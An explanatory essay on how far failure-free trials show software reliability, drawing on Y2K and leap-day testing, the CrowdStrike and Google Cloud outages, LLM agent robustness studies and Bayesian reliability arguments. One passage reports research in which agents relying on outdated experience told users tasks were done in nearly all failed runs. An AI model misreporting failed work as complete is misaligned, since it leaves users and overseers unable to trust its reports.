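A company could observe the whole four-year leap cycle in 24 hours by running 1,461 servers, each with its clock set to a different day of the cycle.

### Setting the clock forward

Software engineers had plenty of practice at this by 2012 because of the Year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. NASA's *Year 2000 Agency Test and Certification Guidelines and Requirements* (1998) describes "time-shift testing", in which testers either change a system's clock or install software that intercepts requests for the time and returns a false date. The system should be separate from live operations, and the testers may have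 to change the dates in its databases to match. They back everything up before the test, then erase the storage and restore the backup afterwards, because files dated in a future year can cause new faults.

A tester could have checked Azure's expiry calculation without moving any clock by running it on each of the 1,461 dates in a four-year cycle, which takes a fraction of a second. A tester who chose dates at random would have needed 4,376 of them, by the formula for clean trials, to have a 95% chance of including 29 February. But testing the calculation alone would have revealed only the bad date. Microsoft would have had to move the clock for a whole test cluster and leave it running for several hours to see the servers go out of service one after another.

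For slower tests it pays to choose the dates well. The Department of Labor's *Date Specific Y2K System Compliance*, a list for US state employment agencies, recommends particular days and also "rollovers", in which the clock starts at 23:55 and runs past midnight to 00:05. These are its main entries, with the kind of fault that each can expose:

| Test date | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| 1 January and 9 September 1999 | Programs that use 99 as a code, for example for "no date" |
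| 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000 | Two-digit years that go from 99 to 00 |
| 28 February to 1 March 2000 | Programs that omit 29 February |
| 10 October 2000 | Fields too short for a two-digit day and month |
| 31 December 2000 | Programs that allow only 365 days in a year |
| First month-end, quarter-end, pay period and billing period | Errors in accounting cycles |

The five rollovers on the list take just under 25 hours in total, but the dates they test are spread over a year. The entry for 31 December matters because a leap-year fault may not appear on leap day. NASA tells testers to test day 366 and the day after for systems that number the days of the year instead of storing a month and a day.

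Systems also pass dates to one another, so they may each work alone but fail together. An end-to-end test takes a whole business function through every system that supports it, as *Defense Computers* (1999) explains. That report, by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares four military tests with GAO's testing guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998). Under the guide, agencies should get the outside organisations they exchange data with to take part, and confirm first that the networks between them are ready. The military's logistics staff ran each test for five days, starting the day before the critical date, to follow a process from one side of that date to the other. A test of the invoice agent could similarly follow an invoice that arrives on 30 December until the agent pays it in January.

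*Using the Lessons of Y2K to Improve Information Systems Architecture* describes a large test by the joint US and South Korean military command. The staff moved the clocks forward on 33 systems at 11 sites, including a ship at sea, and sent realistic messages through them across three midnights: the start of 2000, the start of 29 February and the end of that day. They first ran the same script without the simulated dates as a baseline. Each run had 253 steps and took three hours. The exercise lasted nine days, involved more than 200 people and cost over $6.61 million, including planning. Every system had already passed its own Year 2000 certification, yet the combined test found date-related anomalies.

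### What a simulated date leaves out

Changing the clock in a test system doesn't change it anywhere else. If the invoice agent's clock reads 31 December while the bank's reads 10 June, the bank may reject a payment dated six months ahead. The testers can replace the bank with a simulation, but then they learn only how the agent copes with the behaviour they expect from the bank.

A certificate that expires in September will also be invalid in a test that simulates 31 December, and NASA warns that licences, passwords, user accounts and network access can expire too. A system may also delete files that appear to be out of date. Testers can avoid expired credentials by issuing longer-lasting ones or skipping the checks. At Azure, this could have hidden the fault, which was in the code that created certificates. A test that supplied each virtual machine with a ready-made certificate would have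 passed.

Some systems are too important to test this way. GAO reports that the Department of Defense could not put four of 31 communications systems through Year 2000 conditions, for reasons of safety, security or operational necessity. (Language models bring a difficulty of their own, since other clues in their input may contradict the date they are given.)

Simulating a date also doesn't reproduce what people do on the real one, when suppliers may be pressing for payment before the holidays and the accounts office may be short of staff. During the 2012 outage, so many customers visited Azure's status page that it became intermittently unavailable, which added to the calls to customer support, where waits were already long. GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999), a guide to planning for the first day of 2000, warned that organisations remained vulnerable despite their progress in repairing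 and testing their systems.

### Leap-day faults in 2024

Companies still release software that fails on leap day, although it is among the easiest dates to test. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped taking payments, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that only staffed stations could still process payments. The card machines were down for more than ten hours, according to a New Zealand Herald report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Happy Leap Day* (2024). The Canberra Times' *Leap year glitch shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* reported that the head of Invenco, which supplied the payment software, blamed a "leap year glitch". The airline Avianca issued boarding passes dated 1 March. TechRadar's *Some major tech firms still can't program their software to deal with leap days* also reports failures in Citrix and Sophos products.

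Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) continues a collection of leap-day bug reports that began in 2016 or earlier. The reports show that these bugs persist but not how common they are, because nobody lists the systems that worked.

Four Japanese prefectures became unable to issue driving licences at about 8:15 p.m. on leap day, according to a message that Ewell (2024) forwarded to a time zone mailing list in *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures*. The message's writer did not know how the date had caused the failure. If the date was the cause, a ten-minute test around midnight would have ended about 20 hours before the fault appeared.

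### A fault that depends on running time

Even a test of every date in the calendar can miss a fault that depends on how long a machine has been running. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an urgent order about the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). After 248 days of continuous power, a software counter in each of the aircraft's generator control units would exceed its maximum value and overflow, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four main units had started at the same time, they would enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight.

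The FAA does not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a signed 32-bit counter that advances 100 times a second:

2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

The coverage formula does not apply here because the cycle starts at power-on, not on a fixed date. A trial that starts with a freshly powered unit cannot reach the overflow in its first 247 days, and every restart resets the count. Frequent releases can therefore hide such a fault. If a team restarts its software every week to install a new version, a counter that overflows after 30 days will not do so until the team stops releasing for that long, perhaps during a freeze before the holiday peak.

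Running 248 aircraft for a day each would not reveal the fault either. But operators can stagger the starting times, which they cannot do with leap day. If one unit starts a month before the others, it will overflow a month earlier and give warning. In a laboratory, testers can set a counter just below its limit, much as they would set a clock to 28 February. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, though the FAA does not describe the method.

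The FAA ordered airlines to turn off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. Two such intervals total 240 days, so an airline that missed one shutdown would still be within the limit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a requirement to install new software.

A company can likewise restart a system regularly to keep it within the running time already observed. If the invoice agent ran without interruption throughout its 90-day trial, restarting it every 60 days would keep it inside that range. This protects only against faults that a restart clears, such as the overflow of a counter held in memory. It would not stop a disk from slowly filling with logs or an invoice number from running out of digits.

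## Inputs absent from the trial at CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

Some faults appear only when a system receives an input that nobody has sent before, so a test team can't predict their timing the way it can predict leap day or a counter overflow. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a data file that was the first to use a particular field, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed.

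### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike changes the program in ordinary software releases. Between releases, it sends out files of detection rules, which are data and not code, to respond quickly to new attacks.

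In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new rule type's definition, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. For each field, a rule could contain a pattern to match or a wildcard, which matches anything. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, because the sensor did not have to read the missing value.

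CrowdStrike tested only rules with a wildcard in the 21st field. This was true of every rule in the 12 automated test cases that staff had chosen to represent normal use. The stress test, which covered performance and the volume of detections, also used a rule that matched any possible value.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that earlier rules of this type had also worked as expected in live use. The company released the first ones on 5 March, after a successful stress test, and three more updates between 8 and 24 April. On 19 July it sent out two more rules, one of which had a pattern in the 21st field. A validation program passed the file because it checked the rules against the definition, which specified 21 inputs. When Windows next notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read from an invalid address and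 crashed the computer. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

### What the 136 days counted

There were 136 days between the first release and the crash. Suppose that a million computers ran the sensor throughout. How strong the clean record looks then depends on the unit:

| Unit | Clean exposures before 19 July | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-days | 136 million | 1 in 45 million |
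| Days | 136 | 2.2% |
| Rule updates | 4 | 53% |
| Updates with a pattern in the 21st field | 0 | 100% |

Only the last row concerns the fault. Until 19 July, updates with a pattern in the 21st field had a weight of zero in the sensor's operational profile, so the clean record gave no information about how often they would fail. Such an update was almost certain to crash the computer. The record correctly described the updates that CrowdStrike had been sending. But the weight depended on those updates, not on the sensor, and an engineer could change it by writing a single rule.

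A trial's exposure to a fault is the number of times the fault's triggering condition occurred. Using more computers or running the trial longer increases that number only if the inputs already include the condition. Here, one computer and one suitable rule would have been enough to trigger the fault.

### Staged code and unstaged data at Google Cloud

On 29 May 2025 Google added quota checks to Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services against its policies, and released the code region by region. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty part was "never exercised during this rollout" because it ran only after a certain kind of policy change.

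That change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, when a new policy with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds. In each region the new code tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* (2025) describes the code as dormant until that policy arrived.

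The staged release did not reveal the fault because the faulty part did not run in the early regions. More stages or longer waits between them would only have added more observations without failures. By 12 June the new version was in every region, with no evidence about how the faulty part would behave.

The Google Cloud crash needed both the new code and the blank policy. Staging limits the damage only if it applies to whichever arrives last. Google staged the code, which came first, but the policy then reached every region at once. CrowdStrike also released its rules without stages, after the code they crashed was already in place.

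Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025, but the trigger was a change in the size of a file (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a database query produced a list of traits for a model that detects automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent the list to its whole network. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software had a limit of 200. A change to database permissions made the query return duplicates, which pushed the list over the limit and caused the software that routes customers' traffic to fail. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to find because the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old one. The network kept failing and recovering, so engineers at first suspected an attack. At 288 lists a day, the network could have loaded 100,000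 lists of normal size in a year without testing the limit.

### Logging what a trial exercised

A team can record what each run exercised and count only the runs that tested the code in question. Coverage tools already count how often each line of a program runs. On 11 June, the count for the faulty part of Google's new quota code would have been zero in every region, and Google could have sent the code a test policy before going further.

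The same tool would probably have missed the other two faults. CrowdStrike's sensor uses the same few lines of code to fetch any field, so those lines had run many times for the first 20. To find the fault, someone would have needed a log of the values in each field and would have had to notice that the 21st had only ever held a wildcard. A log of which fields were present would have been misleading, since the 21st was present in every rule. At Cloudflare, the code that loads the list ran constantly, and only a record of the largest list so far, compared with the limit of 200, would have shown the gap.

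For the invoice agent, the log should record each invoice's format, supplier, currency, length and type, as well as which tools the agent called and which optional fields it filled in. Suppose the 90-day trial covers 20,000 invoices without a serious error. Sixty are credit notes, 12 are in a foreign currency, and none is in the electronic format that a large supplier will introduce next year. The 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 4.9% for credit notes and 22% for foreign-currency invoices, and the trial provides no bound below 100% for the new format. If all 12 foreign-currency invoices came from one supplier, they may not be independent tests, and the 22% bound could be too low.

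After the trial, the company can keep using the log to send any invoice from a category with a count of zero to a person. CrowdStrike did something similar after the crash by changing its validation program to accept only wildcards in the 21st field, so that sensors already in use received only inputs they had handled before.

However, a log can show a zero only for a category that someone has defined. Before the supplier announces its new format, the log has no row for it. Similarly, a coverage tool doesn't count checks that nobody wrote. CrowdStrike's code didn't check the length of the list, and Google's didn't handle blank values. If Google had run its new code on a complete policy in early June, the tool could have marked every line as covered, and the blank policy would still have crashed the code.

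A trial can also omit combinations of inputs. Testing each of 21 fields once with a real pattern takes 21 tests, which would have been enough at CrowdStrike, but some faults depend on two or three fields together. Testing every combination of patterns and wildcards across the 21 fields would take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, tests.

A log of inputs also doesn't show when the meaning of an input changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of the software through which AI agents use GitHub, a site for storing code. If an agent asks to create a project and gives only its name, version 1.3 makes the project public and version 1.4 makes it private. The logged request is the same. In some other examples, the tool's published description is also unchanged, so comparing descriptions doesn't reveal the difference either. Rollback is also risky, since a team that returned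 from version 1.4 to 1.3 could start publishing code it meant to keep private.

### Which remedies would have caught the faults

CrowdStrike's most effective remedy is a check that runs when engineers build the sensor, so it needs no observation. A program confirms that the number of fields in the definition matches the number of values the code supplies. This would have exposed the mismatch in February, before any customer had the new version. CrowdStrike wrote the check on the day of the crash and had it in use eight days later.

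The company now also tests every field with something other than a wildcard, which would have found the fault in February as well. Another change, running each new rule through the real sensor software before release, would have found it on 19 July. A further check stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, which would have prevented the crash but not revealed the mismatch.

If CrowdStrike had released the rules in stages and monitored the first group of computers, the fault would have reached only that group. An everyday Windows event triggered the crash, so an hour of observation with the new rules would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, which 136 days with the old rules had not done.

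At Google, code to handle blank values would have prevented the crash. The company also blames the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets it turn on new code for a few internal projects first and then region by region. Its report, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduced on its status page, says that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging". But that depends on when the code is turned on at each stage, because a flag controls where the new code is active, not which policies reach it. If the code had been on only for internal projects when the blank policy arrived, the damage would have been limited to those projects. If Google had turned it on everywhere during the two quiet weeks beforehand, the outage would have been the same. A flag therefore needs an accompanying rule that the code must run on both realistic and damaged policies in one stage before it moves to the next.

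ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google had a "red button" for turning off the new checks. Such a switch shortens an outage but doesn't prevent one. Cloudflare plans to add more such switches and to check the files it generates itself as carefully as files from users. The second measure would have caught the fault if it included rejecting an oversized list and keeping the previous one.

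Releasing the data in stages too would have contained all three incidents. Each company had a reason to move fast, because Google Cloud's quotas apply worldwide and the attackers CrowdStrike defends against change their methods quickly. But these faults caused crashes almost as soon as the data arrived, so even a ten-minute pause after the first region would have spared most of the others. Catching a fault that silently produces wrong answers takes a longer pause or a better check.

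### Agents that try to read everything

A conventional invoice program has code for each format it accepts and will usually reject a file in any other. A language model tries to process any file it receives, without separate code for each format. A format's absence from the trial log is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than it was at CrowdStrike, because the agent may well process that format correctly.

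Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices in six layouts. They used two models from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small. Each model saw worked examples from three table-based layouts and then extracted values from invoices in three column-based layouts. Of the values extracted, 95.2% were correct for Gemini and 91.5% for Mistral. An older statistical classifier had scored 91.9% on layouts from its training and 67.2% on an unfamiliar one. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier's unfamiliar layout was a different one, but the gap is large. With about 50 fields on each invoice, 95% accuracy still means two or three wrong values per invoice, and these errors would not cause a crash.

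Changes in meaning cause more trouble than changes in appearance. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to use tools and then altered the tools. The model handled results that came as tables or raw text instead of the structured format it had learned. It did worse when a tool returned nothing, and its accuracy dropped sharply when two tools had to run in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the change.

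Long trials have a further problem if the agent remembers its earlier work, because what it remembers can go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One change renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". Others kept a number's range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1, for example, went from highest to lowest. The services accepted outdated requests without an error and ignored unknown fields. Six models then did the same tasks with experience of the current version, the other version, or neither.

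When the documentation did not explain what the numbers meant, the models succeeded in 63% of tasks if they had no experience, 100% if their experience was current and 23% if it was outdated. With complete documentation, models without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks. Models with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%, and they repeated the request that had worked before, often without looking anything up. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

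More experience made this worse. After a change, 46% of runs succeeded when the agent had done one earlier task of the same kind, 33% when it had done three, and 26% when it had done ten. An invoice agent with a memory could therefore finish a clean 90-day trial less able to handle the supplier's new format than it was on the first day. If the new format gave amounts in cents instead of euros, the agent might pay a hundred times too much and report success. The experiment stopped at ten earlier tasks and used very simple services, so the size of the effect after 20,000 invoices is unknown. The effect was also smaller, at 20 to 30 percentage points instead of 53, when agents kept notes or saved scripts rather than the whole conversation.

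Agents are more likely to notice a change that produces an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into 24 multi-step tasks for six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values. Renaming a field did not clearly reduce the agents' success when it led to an error message, unlike the silent renaming in the calendar experiment.

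Newer and larger models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions, context and tool descriptions in 50 professional and software tasks for ten models. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their original score on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 5.7% and 12.6%. A false description of a tool lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success by 21 points, while removing the tool lowered it by only 5, perhaps because a missing tool is easier to notice. This comparison is based on 19 cases of each change. In 27 of 30 failed runs, another model did not remark that anything might be wrong.

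These changes are also common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest versions of 515 tool servers, which are programs that give AI agents access to outside services. By the latest versions, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools. In a separate sample of servers hosted online by third parties, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks, about as long as the invoice trial. A bank's payment system is presumably more stable than a hobbyist's server, but a company with several hundred suppliers will probably see some of their formats change every year.

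In the calendar experiment, telling the agents that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back what the service had stored, compare it with the request and correct any difference raised it to 91%, or to 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls. Kraishan found that a general instruction to check each result did not improve detection. Reading back may work better because it gives the agent something specific to compare. An invoice agent would have to do this before sending the payment.

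Once a supplier has announced a new format, the company can ask for samples. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote the same set of tools in up to 32 equivalent ways and tested 11 models on 2,748 tasks. Success ranged from zero to 97% depending on the version, and the hardest version differed between models. For a given model, about 100 of the real tasks ranked the versions almost as the full set did (a correlation of 0.81), while simple test instructions written from the tool descriptions ranked them much less accurately (at most 0.57). The company should therefore test its own agent on about 100 of the supplier's real invoices, converted to the new format. Even if the agent handles all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be 3%, so staff would have reason to check the first live invoices before the agent pays them.

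## What failure-free running time proves about life-critical software

A failure rate of 3% would be unacceptable for software that controls an airliner. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Showing that a program meets this requirement is difficult.

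### Testing for a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in 1993 that no practical amount of testing is enough. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treats the program as a black box that receives inputs and returns right or wrong answers. If the program has the same small chance of failing on every input, the testing time depends only on the failure rate. A program that just meets their requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or one per ten billion hours, runs for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. For a less strict requirement of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three calls for three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years.

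| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure, at 1 per 10 billion hours | Clean running needed for 95% confidence in 1 per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Testing many copies at once divides the waiting time by the number of copies, but Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Copies of an ordinary program are cheaper. Three million phones could log three billion hours in six weeks, but all of those hours would fall in the same six weeks of the year.

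Systems that receive few inputs are much easier to test if testers can supply the inputs faster than they arrive in real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program with ten inputs a second would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing to fail once, and a program with one input a month would take 16 days. The monthly program can tolerate a much higher risk of failure per input because it handles so few. This helps with month-ends, though not with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. If the invoice company could replay a month-end in an hour, it could run the 299 it needs for a 1% failure rate in under two weeks. But it would have trouble finding 299 realistic month-ends, because five years of records contain only 60.

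### Growth models and backup versions

Testers normally repair each fault they find. A reliability-growth model uses the history of failures and repairs to estimate the repaired program's failure rate without testing it from scratch. Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model of this kind to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. In the fitted model, it falls to about a quarter of its previous value with each repair. To meet the aircraft requirement, a program with ten inputs a second may fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. According to the model, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the last of the 23 faults would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this average wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

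Another idea comes from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a component because worn-out parts seldom fail at the same moment. For software, separate teams can write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Testers can check a single version's one-in-a-million rate in five weeks.

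Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in that hour could be as high as 1%. Testing can't settle whether the versions are independent, because that would require observing joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a test of 100 years would probably not include one. At lower levels of reliability, where joint failures are common enough to count, experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

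Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately still make mistakes on the same ones. Suppose, as an extreme example, that half of all teams would get 29 February wrong and every other date right. Two teams' versions of the program then have a one-in-four chance of both containing the error, and if they do, they fail together on every leap day. Averaged over all teams, a version fails on one day in 2,922, so assuming that versions fail independently would give a joint failure only about once in 23,000 years.

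### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in a different way. They accept that growth models give accurate predictions for software with modest requirements, but use data from tests of a command and control system to show why the models are not enough for stricter ones. The times are in units of execution time, and the last column is the test time divided by the estimated mean time to the next failure.

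| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the testers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A 90-day trial on one machine has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exposing a given fault of this kind. If the program contains 300 such faults, together they still cause a failure about once every 17 years.

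A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. They therefore ask what such a run predicts. Let λ be the program's unknown failure rate per hour, and assume that it stays constant. The chance of no failure in t₀ hours is then e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every value of λ from zero upwards the same weight, p(λ) = 1. By Bayes' theorem, the weight of each λ after a clean run is proportional to e^(−λt₀). The area under that curve is 1/t₀, so multiplying by t₀ makes the total probability one. The chance of another t hours without failure is the average of e^(−λt) over these weights:

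P(t more clean hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. One failure-free year therefore gives an even chance of a second, while a 95% chance of one more year requires 19 failure-free years. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first.

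Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is strange. Its total weight is infinite, and it gives a rate between one and two failures an hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one. They therefore also try more realistic priors. In one example, the program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours (114 years), and the test runs for 1,000 hours (six weeks) without a failure. An observer who concludes from this test that the program meets the requirement must have nearly believed it beforehand. One of the priors that leads to this conclusion gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins, and the six weeks of testing add only 4.2 percentage points.

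### When past and future inputs differ

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes guidelines on judging software by its operating history. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states that claiming fewer than 10^(−x) failures per hour requires about 3 × 10^x failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10^x for 99%. The multipliers are −ln(0.05) and −ln(0.01). The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the last two columns below convert the hours into years for a single machine.

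| Level | Failures per hour, below | Clean years, 95% confidence | Clean years, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 342 | 525 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 | 5,250 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,200 | 52,500 |

For systems that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, observation is counted in demands instead of hours. The lowest level requires 30 demands without a failure, close to the 29 month-ends the invoice agent needs.

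Ladkin objects that these figures hold only under conditions that the guidelines don't explain well enough for non-experts to apply. The most demanding condition is that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past inputs. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. Engineers enter this mode with a particular combination of inputs. A customer may not know that the mode exists, and the operating history will usually contain no examples of it. If the customer's own equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the new inputs differ from the old ones in only this respect.

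In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The program did not need to know its location, and the developer had deliberately avoided relying on the signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended, which showed that the signals were an input nobody had considered.

A missing season combines both problems. Suppose 1,400 machines run without failure from April to June. They accumulate three million hours, enough for level 2 by the figures above, but none of those hours are in winter. Winter may bring inputs the machines have never received, and it changes conditions that nobody logs, such as room temperature or the load on a shared network. The company can claim level 2 for April to June, but to claim it for the whole year, it needs a history in which each season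 has its proper share.

The failure rate must also stay constant, which Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes too. If a program fails only on 31 December, its chance of completing another 90 days after a clean 90-day run is 100% when those days start in April and zero when they start in November, rather than even.

Ladkin adds that someone must have detected and recorded every failure, including those that another failure hid, and that earlier runs must not affect later ones. A nuclear protection system that resets after each use can meet the second condition, but an invoice agent that remembers its earlier work can't without special treatment. The guidelines name operating systems as a particularly suitable use, but Ladkin doubts that operating systems can meet the conditions in practice, because everything that happens between startup and shutdown counts as one input, and the same sequence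 almost never occurs twice.

### Adding evidence from before the trial

Developers of critical software know more about it than how long it has run. They may have proved parts of it correct or used methods that worked well on earlier products. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can honestly supply. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

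Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands and states no other belief about its reliability. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly 1 in 2,000 if the expert is right and 100% if not, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 1,750, because a very unreliable system would already have failed. Further successes can never bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the expert expressed no belief about lower values.

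Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a different belief, the probability P that the software has no relevant fault at all. If it has none, it will never fail. If it has a fault, suppose that it fails at a fraction q of month-ends. After n clean month-ends, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

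The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is below the maximum, because a system that fails at every month-end would fail the first test. For a belief of P = 50% and a trial of 12 month-ends, the worst value for the following year is about 7%. An agent with that failure rate has a 41% chance of getting through the trial and the same chance of getting through the next year. The formula then gives an 83% chance that the next year is failure-free.

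To reach 83% with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the company would need 57 clean month-ends. The 50% belief has therefore shortened the trial from almost five years to one. The same calculation for other trials gives these chances of 12 clean month-ends to come:

| Clean month-ends in the trial | Every failure rate equally likely | 50% belief in no fault, worst case | 90% belief in no fault, worst case |
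|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% | 94% |
| 12 | 52% | 83% | 97% |
| 57 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that looks pessimistic may not be cautious. If an assessor keeps the 50% belief but assumes that a faulty agent's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, such an agent fails half the time on average. But a few clean month-ends make most of those rates unlikely, and after 12 the predicted chance of a clean year is 97% rather than 83%.

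### Where the prior comes from

In the 90-day trial, which included three month-ends, most of the 67% comes from the company's prior belief of 50%, so someone has to justify that 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An assessor of critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

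A developer's past successes can be evidence about its next product. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and the developer started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it too. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone knows the old ones met the requirement, which is as hard to establish for them as for the new one. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest settling for a belief that the earlier products were close to faultless, but concede that most organisations lack the data even for that. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes experiments to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that the software has no faults, and whether that confidence justifies predictions of failure-free operation.

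A 50% belief that the software has no faults might be reasonable for a short program that calculates due dates, but it would be hard to defend for an agent built on a language model. A single failure would also disprove it, and the worst case would then become a system that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly faultless product do withdraw it and start again.

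The gains in the table also depend on the fault having had a chance to appear during the trial. If the agent's only possible fault is in how it handles year-end, a 50% belief that it has no fault stays at 50% after a clean trial from February to April.

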